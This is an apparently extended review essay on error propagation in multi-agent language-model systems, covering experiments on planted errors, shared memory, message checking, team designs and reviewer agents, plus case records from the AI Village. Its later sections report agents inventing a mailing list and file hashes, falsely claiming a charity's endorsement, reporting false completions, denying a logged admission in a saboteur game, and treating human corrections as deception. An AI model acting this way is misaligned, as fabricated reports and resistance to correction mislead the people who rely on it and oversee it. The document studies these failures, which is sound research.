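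A chain of agents can weaken or amplify an error, depending on how much each agent's output changes when its input changes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure this by running the same question with and without a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. In the simplest case, an agent that turns a difference of size $x$ into one of size $mx$ has a response of $m$, and three agents in a row multiply the original difference by $m_1m_2m_3$. The final difference is therefore 22% of the original if each agent's response is 0.6, and 173% if each is 1.2. The full method, called REPA, tracks four types of error at once, such as factual errors and departures from the source, and adds the contributions when an agent reads several messages.

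Yu and colleagues used these measurements to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output of six kinds of agent team. The correlation between the predicted and observed rankings averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the original error directly to the final output. REPA predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than that method, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that scored the differences could also see a description of the planted error. It was told to ignore the description, but some of the measured spread may still be due to it.

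An agent can also correct an error after the discussion has ended. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions and then had other agents argue for a plausible wrong option. They tested each model once with the discussion in its context, and again in a new conversation containing only a summary of the group's conclusions. The table covers questions the model had first answered correctly on its own.

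| Model | Wrong after reading the discussion | Wrong when asked later with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

GPT-5 recovered nearly all its correct answers once the discussion was removed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of the false beliefs. The summary misled Llama 3.1 8B more than the discussion did. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the range across models is more informative than any one model's figure.

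Xu and colleagues also tested groups with scripted roles, such as an expert who endorses the error and a doubter who eventually agrees. The published GPT-5 figures for these groups conflict. The reported loss of right answers after a summary is only 1.7%, but the reported overall error rate is 39.3%, compared with 17.6% when the model answered alone. A loss of 1.7% could have raised the error rate to about 19% at most, so the figures for discussions without scripted roles are safer to rely on.

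These models could recover because they already knew the answers. An agent asked about a historical event can check a false summary against what it learned in training, but it could not check the registrations for next month's conference that way because its training would not include them.

### One observation that looks like ten

Yu and colleagues found that planted errors reduced accuracy much more when no correct copy remained. They planted errors in the material for questions that require combining facts from several documents, and gave each error either to only one agent or to every agent that read the shared material. Averaged over the six kinds of team, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent had the error and by 16 to 27 points when they all did, depending on which of three Qwen models the agents used.

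The largest of the three models, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared material. If only one agent had the error, the others could still answer from the correct text, but if the shared text was wrong, no agent had a correct version to compare it with. Adding more agents to read the same text would not have given them one.

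A shared record therefore differs from a vote even if the same number of agents endorse the answer. If ten agents each count the registrations, they make ten observations, but if one agent counts and the other nine read its note, there is only one. Suppose that a single count of 1,200 multiplies the odds that 1,200 is right by four. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 80%. Three independent counts that agree would multiply the odds by $4^3=64$ and raise the probability to 98.5%, whereas three copies of one count would leave it at 80%.

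Ten matching entries in a record can be mistaken for ten observations. Jamshidi argues that agents treat repeated exposure to a claim as support for it, so their confidence can grow without new evidence.

Xie and colleagues' equation assumes this kind of response because it treats every message as a separate chance for the reader to be persuaded. With an adoption rate of 0.37, the probability that a reader adopts an error is 37% after one message, $1-0.63^3\approx75\%$ after three and 99% after ten, even if all ten messages repeat the same note. An agent that kept track of sources would give the later copies no extra weight.

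Xu and colleagues' results suggest that real agents fall between these two extremes. As the group arguing for a wrong answer grew from one agent to seven, the share of right answers that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned rose from about 37% to 56% and then levelled off. If each agent had independently had a 37% chance of changing a right answer, seven agents would have changed 96% of them. The models may have discounted some of the repetition, or some of their answers may have been ones that no number of messages would change. The test also does not isolate the effect of repetition, because each additional agent gave its own made-up support for the error.

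With scripted roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then declined. In groups of nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that so much coordinated agreement led the models to discount it. Agents that copy an accidental error into a shared file may not show the same signs of coordination.

### Keeping track of sources in the record

If every entry names the entry it came from, software can trace ten confirmations back to a single original entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested this in MemClaw, a commercial memory service from the company where several of the researchers work. They stored 50 chains of four entries, in which an observation led to a hypothesis, a remedy and a check of the remedy. The software traced all 50 chains back to the first entry and correctly identified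 the writer of every entry.

In this test, the researchers' program supplied the link to the earlier entry. An agent that copied a figure without naming its source would leave no link to follow. The test measured only whether the service kept the links. It did not test whether agents that could see the links believed fewer false claims.

Where links are missing, Yu and colleagues' method can help find the agent where a fault began. It measures how much each agent's work got worse and subtracts the part explained by the agents before it. When the researchers disabled one agent in a team, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at each agent's own change. The method needs a fault-free run for comparison. A missing piece of work is also probably easier to trace than a plausible false number.

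### Marking an entry as outdated

Correcting a shared record also requires dealing with the old entry. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of conflicting facts to MemClaw, such as two different regions for the same service. In all 90 cases where MemClaw stored both entries of a pair, it marked the older one as outdated, which took about six seconds. Other agents could see a new entry after about one second, so they could briefly find both versions.

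However, the service often failed to store both entries. It rejected 206 of 400 writes, mostly because they looked like duplicates of existing entries. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of these rejections, but the duplicate filter could also discard real corrections. "Registrations: 120" is almost identical to "Registrations: 1,200", so the filter could remove the correction before the service compared the two figures.

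Marking the older entry as outdated also favours the latest claim, whether or not it is true. If one agent records the correct count of 120 on Monday and another miscounts and records 1,200 on Tuesday, this rule marks 120 as outdated.

### Supplying evidence and checking messages

Yu and colleagues found that, without planted errors, giving retrieved passages from source documents to one agent chosen by their method raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving the same passages to every agent used considerably more tokens. Compared with supplying one agent, it was 2 points more accurate with the 9-billion-parameter model, more accurate by a larger margin with the third model, and 4 points less accurate with the largest model. The gain from retrieval shows that evidence helps agents answer questions, but not whether they would use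 it to correct an error already in their notes.

Jamshidi combined outside checks with limits on unreliable agents' influence, including isolating some of them. The share of claims that were false fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%, and the estimated reproduction number fell from 1.08 to 0.81. A value below 1 means each adoption leads to fewer than one further adoption on average, so an error tends to die out. These results are for all the measures combined.

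Xie and colleagues instead check messages as they pass between agents. A language model splits each message into single claims, and a small classifier compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the system returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. The lightest version labels all other claims as unverified and lets them pass. A middle version checks such claims if they come from influential agents, and the strictest version checks them all, using a knowledge base the researchers built.

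Across three frameworks, the three versions of the message check kept the error out of the final output in an average of 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. The lightest version averaged 89%, but its result in one setting was only 58.3%. Self-review, in which agents check their own messages before sending them, kept the error out in only 32% of all runs, two thirds of which used wording designed to make the false claim persuasive. With plainly worded claims, which are closer to honest mistakes, self-review succeeded in 73 to 100% of runs, depending on the framework, and the message checks succeeded in 92 to 100%.

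Blocking bad claims was essential. When the system still checked claims but no longer held back or returned the bad ones, it prevented only 3.1% of final errors, about the same as the 2.2% without any protection. Each usable result without the planted error took about 21,000 tokens with the lightest version of the checks and 58,000 with the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

The checks slowed the spread of the error but did not stop it. In one framework where all agents share a conversation, the lightest version of the checks cut the estimated adoption rate from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share of agents affected at the end from 76% to 17%. But the estimated correction rate in the protected runs was zero, so by the researchers' condition for growth, the error would have kept spreading if the runs had continued. This could matter in a project that lasts for weeks, though it may not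 in a short task.

### Answering before reading

An agent can also protect itself by forming its own answer before it considers what others have written. Xu and colleagues tested a similar method by prompting a model to settle on an answer from its own knowledge, compare the group's claims with it, and justify any change. In a discussion without scripted roles, GPT-4o abandoned 17.8% of its correct answers with this prompt and 46.0% without it. Another prompt, which asked the model to examine how the others were trying to persuade it, reduced the figure to 26.5%. The discussion was already in the model's input in these tests, so the model did not strictly answer before reading it. The method also depends on the model having relevant knowledge.

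Training an agent to resist false claims can also make it reject correct ones. After Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of agents resisting false claims, it abandoned 18.2% of its right answers in the scripted discussions, down from 99.5%. But when the other agents argued for the correct answer, the trained model switched to a wrong one on 38.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Adding training examples in which the other agents were right cut that figure to 1.1%, though the share of right answers abandoned because of false claims rose slightly, to 21.5%.

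## Benchmark tests of agent teams on long tasks with tools

In most of the experiments, every agent read the same question, and a wrong answer did no harm before the researchers marked it. In long tasks with tools, an agent that deletes a file or sends an email changes the situation for every agent that comes after it. Agents may also see different things, for example when one opens a registration database while another reads a venue's website. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake with probability $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$. It may still recover from some mistakes, because a failed test or a rejected booking can reveal them.

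Teams on long tasks also tend to divide the work instead of repeating it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks provide no redundancy, so every part has to be right. Suppose three agents are each right with probability 0.9 and err independently. If they all answer the same question and vote, the majority is right with probability 0.972. If each does a third of the job, the whole job is right with probability $0.9^3=0.729$.

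### Six benchmarks and five designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared models' errors on leaderboards.) They extended the study in 2026 to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. It used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have stronger successors.

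The benchmarks covered financial analysis (Finance Agent), research across several websites (BrowseComp-Plus), crafting objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work such as email and calendars (Workbench), repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench). Kim and colleagues compared five designs:

- A single agent does the whole task and keeps its full history.
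- In the independent design, three agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs.
- In the centralised design, a coordinator assigns work to three agents, checks what they return and combines it, over up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- The hybrid design has a coordinator but also lets the workers exchange messages.

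All five had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues say they also matched computation, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the match seems to have been loose. Under their settings, a single agent could take ten turns of its loop, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, and single agents 7.2. The teams also had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens at nearly the same success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens, so the comparison, if anything, favours the teams.

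### Where teams gained and lost

The table gives average success rates, with the benchmarks in order of the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
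| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |

Compared with a single agent, the results ranged from a gain of 80.8% for centralised teams on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but it would be about −15% without the Finance Agent benchmark.

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts can be done separately. One agent can search for news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often searched too narrowly. Most of the improvement came from dividing the research rather than from checking it. Independent agents, which never compared their findings, raised the score from 35% to about 55%. Coordination or debate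 added another six to eight points.

PlanCraft has the opposite structure. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added messages but no information.

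On web research, the benefit of adding agents may depend on how much each one has to read. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models and found that performance eventually stopped improving or declined as teams grew. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such declines to designs in which agents read everything the others write. In the system it presents, each agent reads only a little of the shared material, and scores on BrowseComp-Plus kept rising up to 128 agents. As the group grew, more of the correct answers relied on evidence that other agents had found.

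That system also tolerated a broken agent. A group of seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an extra agent that failed at every step. However, the broken agent published nothing, so the test doesn't show whether the group can resist one that publishes false claims.

### Why strong single agents gain less

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. According to this formula, adding agents helps less as the single agent's score rises, and starts to reduce success once that score exceeds about 45%.

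On SWE-bench Verified, working in centralised teams raised the average score of weaker models and lowered that of stronger ones. The three models that scored below 45% alone averaged 20.0% alone and 36.7% in centralised teams. The six that scored above 45% alone averaged 68.3% alone and 57.5% in centralised teams. As with self-correction, the stronger agents had more successes that could be turned into failures.

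Part of this contrast may be due to chance. Each model attempted only 20 of the SWE-bench tasks, so a model that happened to do well alone would tend to do worse in a second test whether or not it had teammates. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens, from $p=0.004$ to $p=0.105$ for the relevant term, when the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains significant after this adjustment. But the score's effect mostly reflects that teams do better on tasks that single agents also find easier, which would be true without any threshold.

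Whether a team outperforms a single agent can depend more on the type of task than on the single agent's score. Single agents were about equally successful on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but centralised teams did far better than single agents on financial analysis and worse on command-line tasks. On Workbench, decentralised teams scored a few points higher than the single agent, even though its score was well above 45%.

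The formula did not reliably predict the best team for newer models either. It had correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations from the original data. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted the hybrid design every time, but that design scored six to nine points below the best. The best team beat the single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model, though comparing one agent with the best of four teams favours the teams.

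*The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best agents solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified by late 2025. If the 45% threshold holds, teams like those in this study would add little on such tasks. The same model could still score below 45% on a harder project.

### What the error amplification figures measure

The study's best-known numbers measure how errors spread. In Google's announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. A reader could easily conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

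That is impossible, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a general limit. Suppose each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The team then fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n\leq np,$$

so it fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. With three agents that each err 10% of the time, the team fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times as often. No value of $p$ can produce a ratio above 3.

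The expanded version of the study separates two measures. The first is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. The published average success rates were 46.6% for one agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralised teams, so the failure ratio is $0.630/0.534\approx1.18$ for independent teams and $0.537/0.534\approx1.01$ for centralised ones.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the second measure, which uses the tokens in agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they do not communicate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them.

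The amplification figure also did little to explain performance. Its main term in the regression was not significant ($p=0.658$). A related term was significant ($p=0.022$, or 0.030 after the adjustment for six benchmarks), which suggests that amplification may matter more when the single agent's score is high. Neither result is strong evidence, because each design has a single amplification figure for all benchmarks. The regression therefore has only five amplification values and can hardly separate their effect from other differences between the designs. Adding all the coordination measures to a simple formula based on ability, tools and team size raised the share of variation it could predict from 36.0% to only 37.3%.

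The independent design also does not test majority voting, because its final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. If three agents reported 120, 120 and 1,200 registrations, a vote would return 120, but this design would include all three figures in its output.

The study gives some support to checking work before combining it. Teams with a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams left out previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for a single agent. Arithmetic errors rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, so more coordination was not always better.

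Besides checking, centralised teams plan the work, take more than twice as many turns as independent teams and combine the results differently. Any of these differences could have reduced errors. Although centralised teams made fewer factual errors, they completed about as many tasks as one agent. On average, checking seems only to have prevented the losses that came from combining unchecked work.

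### How often verification fails

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled the faults in 1,642 records of agent teams at work, using a list of 14 types they had developed with human annotators. Faults in verification made up 23.5% of the labels. The team stopped too early in 6.2%, did not check its result or checked only part of it in 8.2%, and checked but reached the wrong verdict in 9.1%.

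These percentages are shares of all faults, and one run can have several, so they do not mean that failed verification caused 23.5% of runs to fail. Cemri and colleagues also found verification faults in many successful runs, so a team can skip a check and still be right.

Reviewers in these teams often made only superficial checks. ChatDev, whose agents play the roles of a software company's staff, already had reviewers. When Cemri and colleagues had a reviewer also check whether the program achieved its overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

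*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models in agents that diagnose faults, and compared failed runs with successful ones.

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong verification | Successful runs with a wrong verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

A wrong verification multiplies the odds that the run failed by $66/14\approx4.7$ for Gemini 3 Flash and by about 1.9 for each of the other two models. This link is partly a matter of definition, because any run in which an agent approves a wrong final answer contains a wrong verification. Better verification would not necessarily have rescued the run, since an agent would still have had to find the right answer.

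*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes the failures less to agents' first errors than to later problems with repairing those errors, verifying answers and reaching agreement. It does not include successful runs, so it cannot show how often teams had the same problems and recovered.

### Reviewer agents in software work

Programmers already review one another's changes, so software is a natural place to use agents as reviewers. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether more reviewing agents produce better reviews.

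*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 328 changes to Java programs, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. One team, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each look for one kind of problem, such as poor performance or weak security, and a final model that merges their comments. The single agent received all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. In a second comparison, the agents could use tools to look up surrounding code and detect faults. Each agent in the team had one specialised fault-detection tool, while the single agent had all of them.

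| Reviewer | Fully accurate reviews | Reviews that asked for a useful change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent with all 18 instructions | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Team with tools | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The single agent was more accurate in the first comparison and less accurate in the second, and it used far fewer tokens in both. Language models judged the reviews, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the lack of a consistent advantage for teams matters more than the exact percentages. These teams also divide the work by type of problem, so if the security specialist misses a weakness, no other agent is assigned to find it.

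Asking a second agent to challenge the first is closer to cross-checking. *Adversarial Review* (2026) compared AI agents' review comments with those of human reviewers on 100 real code changes. One agent had an F1 of 0.495, and two working in parallel had 0.503. Two agents that challenged each other scored 0.457 with the first prompt and 0.533 with a revised one. Revising the prompt changed the score almost ten times as much as adding a second parallel agent.

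*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 paired cases in which models from another provider reviewed the work of coding agents. The pilot counted only what the reviewers found, not whether the final program improved, and good comments do not guarantee better software. The paper also describes a practical problem that benchmarks usually avoid. A reviewing model may receive only part of the material or return an unusable reply, so the system must confirm that a review took place before anyone relies on it.

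*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* tested the final programs on 116 contest problems and included self-review. GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6%. Reviewing its own programs raised this to 84.5%, compared with 89.7% after the reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 described earlier. Self-review therefore produced more than two thirds of the gain that Claude's reviews did. Having Claude write the programs alone would have been the better choice, since it solved 91.4% at about $0.23 per problem, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer cost $0.44.

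The gain from self-review was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 started from a higher score. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the model reviewed its own repairs to 500 software faults, following written instructions to check its assumptions and trace how the program would run. The review fixed 8 of the 93 failures and spoiled 2 of the 407 successes, raising the number of successful repairs to 413. The gain could be due to chance ($p=0.109$). If the rates of fixing and spoiling repairs held, self-review would stop helping at an initial accuracy of about 95%. The prompts prohibited the model from running tests, which coding agents can normally do and which might have exposed more failures.

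## Records of long-running agents that share documents

Agents that work together for weeks keep and reread their notes, including the mistakes in them, whereas each benchmark run starts with empty notes. Two projects, the AI Village and Project Vend, have published detailed accounts of such long-running agents. In Project Vend, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its office and later added a manager agent to supervise it.

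### How the AI Village works

AI Digest, a charity that follows what AI systems can do, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. In 2026, Kozobarich counted 27 agents working eight hours a day. The first models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AI Digest's latest list includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer, email address and Google account, and the agents share a chat, documents and code. Before each action, an agent reads instructions from the staff, its memory file, recent chat messages and its recent actions, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. The memory files are separate, but all the agents fill them from the same chat, so one unfounded message can end up in several files in slightly different words.

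Agents keep their memories when the staff set a new goal. An agent that has forgotten something can now use a search tool. Another model reads the chat from a chosen period and answers the agent's question about it. The tool can establish what the agents wrote, but not whether it was true.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show that something can happen but not how often. Each model has one running copy with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from its accumulated notes. There is also no control group of the same agents working without a shared chat. The closest comparison is a few runs in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone. Tekofsky reports that the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole group.

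The choice of cases is another problem, because people write about errors that spread for days but rarely about errors that a second agent corrects in a minute. Language models also wrote many of the project's daily summaries, which AI Digest labels as possibly inaccurate.

### The contact list that never existed

In May and June 2025, the agents were trying to bring 100 people together in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 went looking for the contact list. According to AI Digest, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. Any agent that then searched the shared drive could find a file with a suitable title, which may have made the list seem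 more real.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. AI Digest's day-by-day summary, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so quoting one suggests that the agent has opened the file. The other agents could not check the hashes because they would have needed the files to recalculate them.

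Tekofsky says the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time and blames "sycophantic agreement", the tendency to go along with what others say. The Village runs for two hours a day, so eight hours is all of its working time over four days, and roughly a sixth of the about 48 hours spent on the whole goal.

The agents did check their belief by searching the drive repeatedly, but they found no contacts and seem to have concluded that the list was lost. That inference is more reasonable for agents that often fail to find files that do exist. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a list exists, which is odds of 19 to 1. If its searches find an existing file 90% of the time, each failed search divides the odds by ten, and two independent failures reduce the probability to 16%. If its searches succeed only 20% of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8, and it would take 14 independent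 failures to bring the probability below 50%.

A better check would have been to ask where the 93 names came from. Only o3 could have answered, and it had no form, email thread or document to point to. The other agents could have noticed that none of them remembered adding a name.

Early on, several human viewers, who could still write in the chat at that time, told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and came up with the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version included three venue addresses. After four days, the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

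It isn't clear what changed the agents' minds. On day 73 of the Village, a staff member told them that their sign-up form had definitely not lost any responses, and that one of them had probably invented the loss and the rest had recorded it in their memories. That message concerned a closely related false belief, but the order of events differs between the two accounts. In the day-by-day summary, the agents were discussing the list by day 63, while in the other account o3 invented it after the group had given up on finding a venue, which happened on day 70 according to the summary.

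A related mistake was easier to correct. Two days before the event, the group knew of no confirmed guests. Opus 4 then opened the real sign-up form and found eight registrations. Checking the form once was enough because it contained the answer, whereas no document could have shown as directly that the 93 people did not exist.

The other agents' acceptance of the list is consistent with how they usually responded to o3's requests. AI Digest's *o3*, a page of statistics about the agent, reports that other agents agreed to 96% of its 192 requests and carried out 71%. Agents also agreed to 96% of 306 requests from Claude Opus 4.5, a later member, and carried out 91%, so they did not defer to o3 in particular.

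When agents agree this readily, their agreement is weak evidence that a request makes sense. Suppose a fifth of an agent's requests rest on a mistake. To accept 96% of all requests, the other agents must accept at least 80% of the mistaken ones, even if they accept every sound one. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that a request is sound by at most $1/0.8=1.25$. These counts cover requests to do something, and agents may be more critical of statements of fact, but o3's false list also arrived as a request.

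AI Digest removed o3 in November 2025 after it had, according to Tekofsky, repeatedly spread invented information for months. Binksmith reports that the staff usually divide the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for all the others. The stated purpose is to see how the strongest models behave when weaker ones don't distract them, but the division would also limit the damage from invented information.

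### How a conclusion outlives its evidence

Some false beliefs start from a real event. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website for checking which benefits a person can claim and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated this reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful and wrote into memory that every later message should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

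Agents could have corrected each later version of the claim by checking the original email, but an agent that reads only "Heifer has validated the tool" has no reason to look for that email. Kozobarich reports that agents often catch such errors within a session, because they can compare what they think they did with the log of their actions. Once summaries replace the log, a line such as "I verified before reporting" remains without any record of what the agent verified.

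Small losses compound when an agent repeatedly rewrites its notes. If each rewrite removes the doubt from 20% of the uncertain notes that still express it, only $0.8^5\approx33\%$ of the uncertain notes that remain after five rewrites will still express doubt. To recover the lost doubts, the agent has to return to the source.

o3 had a habit that shows the same loss in a simpler form. When it could not find real data, Tekofsky writes, it filled the gap with plausible placeholder data and later forgot that the data were fake.

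A mistake stored in an agent's memory can also affect how it interprets later events. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated faults in the software it was using, and came to treat its next misclick as another fault. It told the other agents that the software was broken, and they began to doubt their own computers. Each agent had a separate machine, so they could test the claim by trying the same action. When they did this for the faults they had reported, 48% did not recur, according to AI Digest's summary of that week. Some of those faults may have been intermittent, so not all of the reports were necessarily wrong, but the test still gave the agents a second observation, which agreement in the chat could not provide.

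Keeping fuller records does not guarantee that anyone will use them. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and compiled lessons that they later had to learn again. Records can also strengthen a false belief. In one incident, agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them and pointed to their logs. The logs proved only that the agents had searched for the document and discussed it. In a history of the Village, one agent later described the episode as a formative moment in which the agents chose to trust their collective experience.

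### Second opinions that helped and second opinions that misled

On 27 November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the wrong blog while checking a claim by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had told the group that it had answered a comment about gullible agents that a reader had left on Opus's blog. Sonnet thought the message was about Sonnet's own blog and found no such comment on its four posts. At 10:54 a.m., it announced that the comment didn't appear to exist and counted this as the day's fourth "false completion", a task that an agent wrongly reports as done.

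Opus had in fact answered the comment. Four minutes after Sonnet's announcement, Opus pointed out that the comment would be on its own blog, but it still checked whether it had replied. The website opened an empty reply box instead of showing the existing answer. Opus misread this as evidence that it had imagined replying, and posted another answer. It found both answers when it opened the full page, but still published an essay describing its first claim as a hallucination. A reader pointed out the mistake, and about an hour after the first alarm Opus told the group that it had not hallucinated. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* mentions the alarm as an example of the agent auditing itself in public, but omits the outcome.

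Sonnet's second opinion therefore replaced a true belief with a false one. Both agents had checked a blog directly, but Sonnet looked at the wrong blog and Opus looked at a misleading part of the right one. The full page and a reader's prompting settled the matter. A second agent needs to know exactly which page, file or record a claim refers to. A link to the reply in Opus's first message would probably have prevented the confusion.

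In 2026, during a period set aside for reflection, Claude Opus 5 found an error in a claim by another agent, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had been trading on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and had claimed that its markets were slow to resolve. The first correction was also wrong. AI Digest's model-written summary calls Opus 5's review a "cold read" but doesn't describe what Opus 5 consulted, so it may have judged the text afresh or checked the claim against the trading record.

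The same agent's work on a census of AI agents is a clearer example of useful review. Opus 4.6 filed batches of entries, other agents flagged entries that did not match their source records, and Opus 4.6 corrected them. The reviewers offered a second opinion, but they based each objection on a comparison with a record outside the discussion.

Evidence can also fail to persuade a group. In one Village game, agents secretly rolled a die each day, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. Kozobarich recounts that Sonnet 4.5 announced in an ordinary progress report that it had rolled a one. When Opus 4.5 noticed, Sonnet denied having revealed it. Opus 4.6 then produced the time-stamped log, but Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised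 for spreading unverified information.

By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in a correct observation and in the log that confirmed it. The game rewarded lying, so a confident denial may be less persuasive in ordinary work. But the outcome depended on how much the agents trusted a log compared with a claim, and adding more agents that could not find the message would not have helped.

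Sharing information helped agents in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they had beaten, others switched to those games, and Tekofsky reports that the imitators scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared messages about the contest, agents stayed with the first game they tried. This is one of the few Village results with any kind of comparison. An agent that tries a recommended game soon finds out whether it can make progress, so a bad recommendation is unlikely to become a lasting belief.

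### The agent that thought it had been hacked

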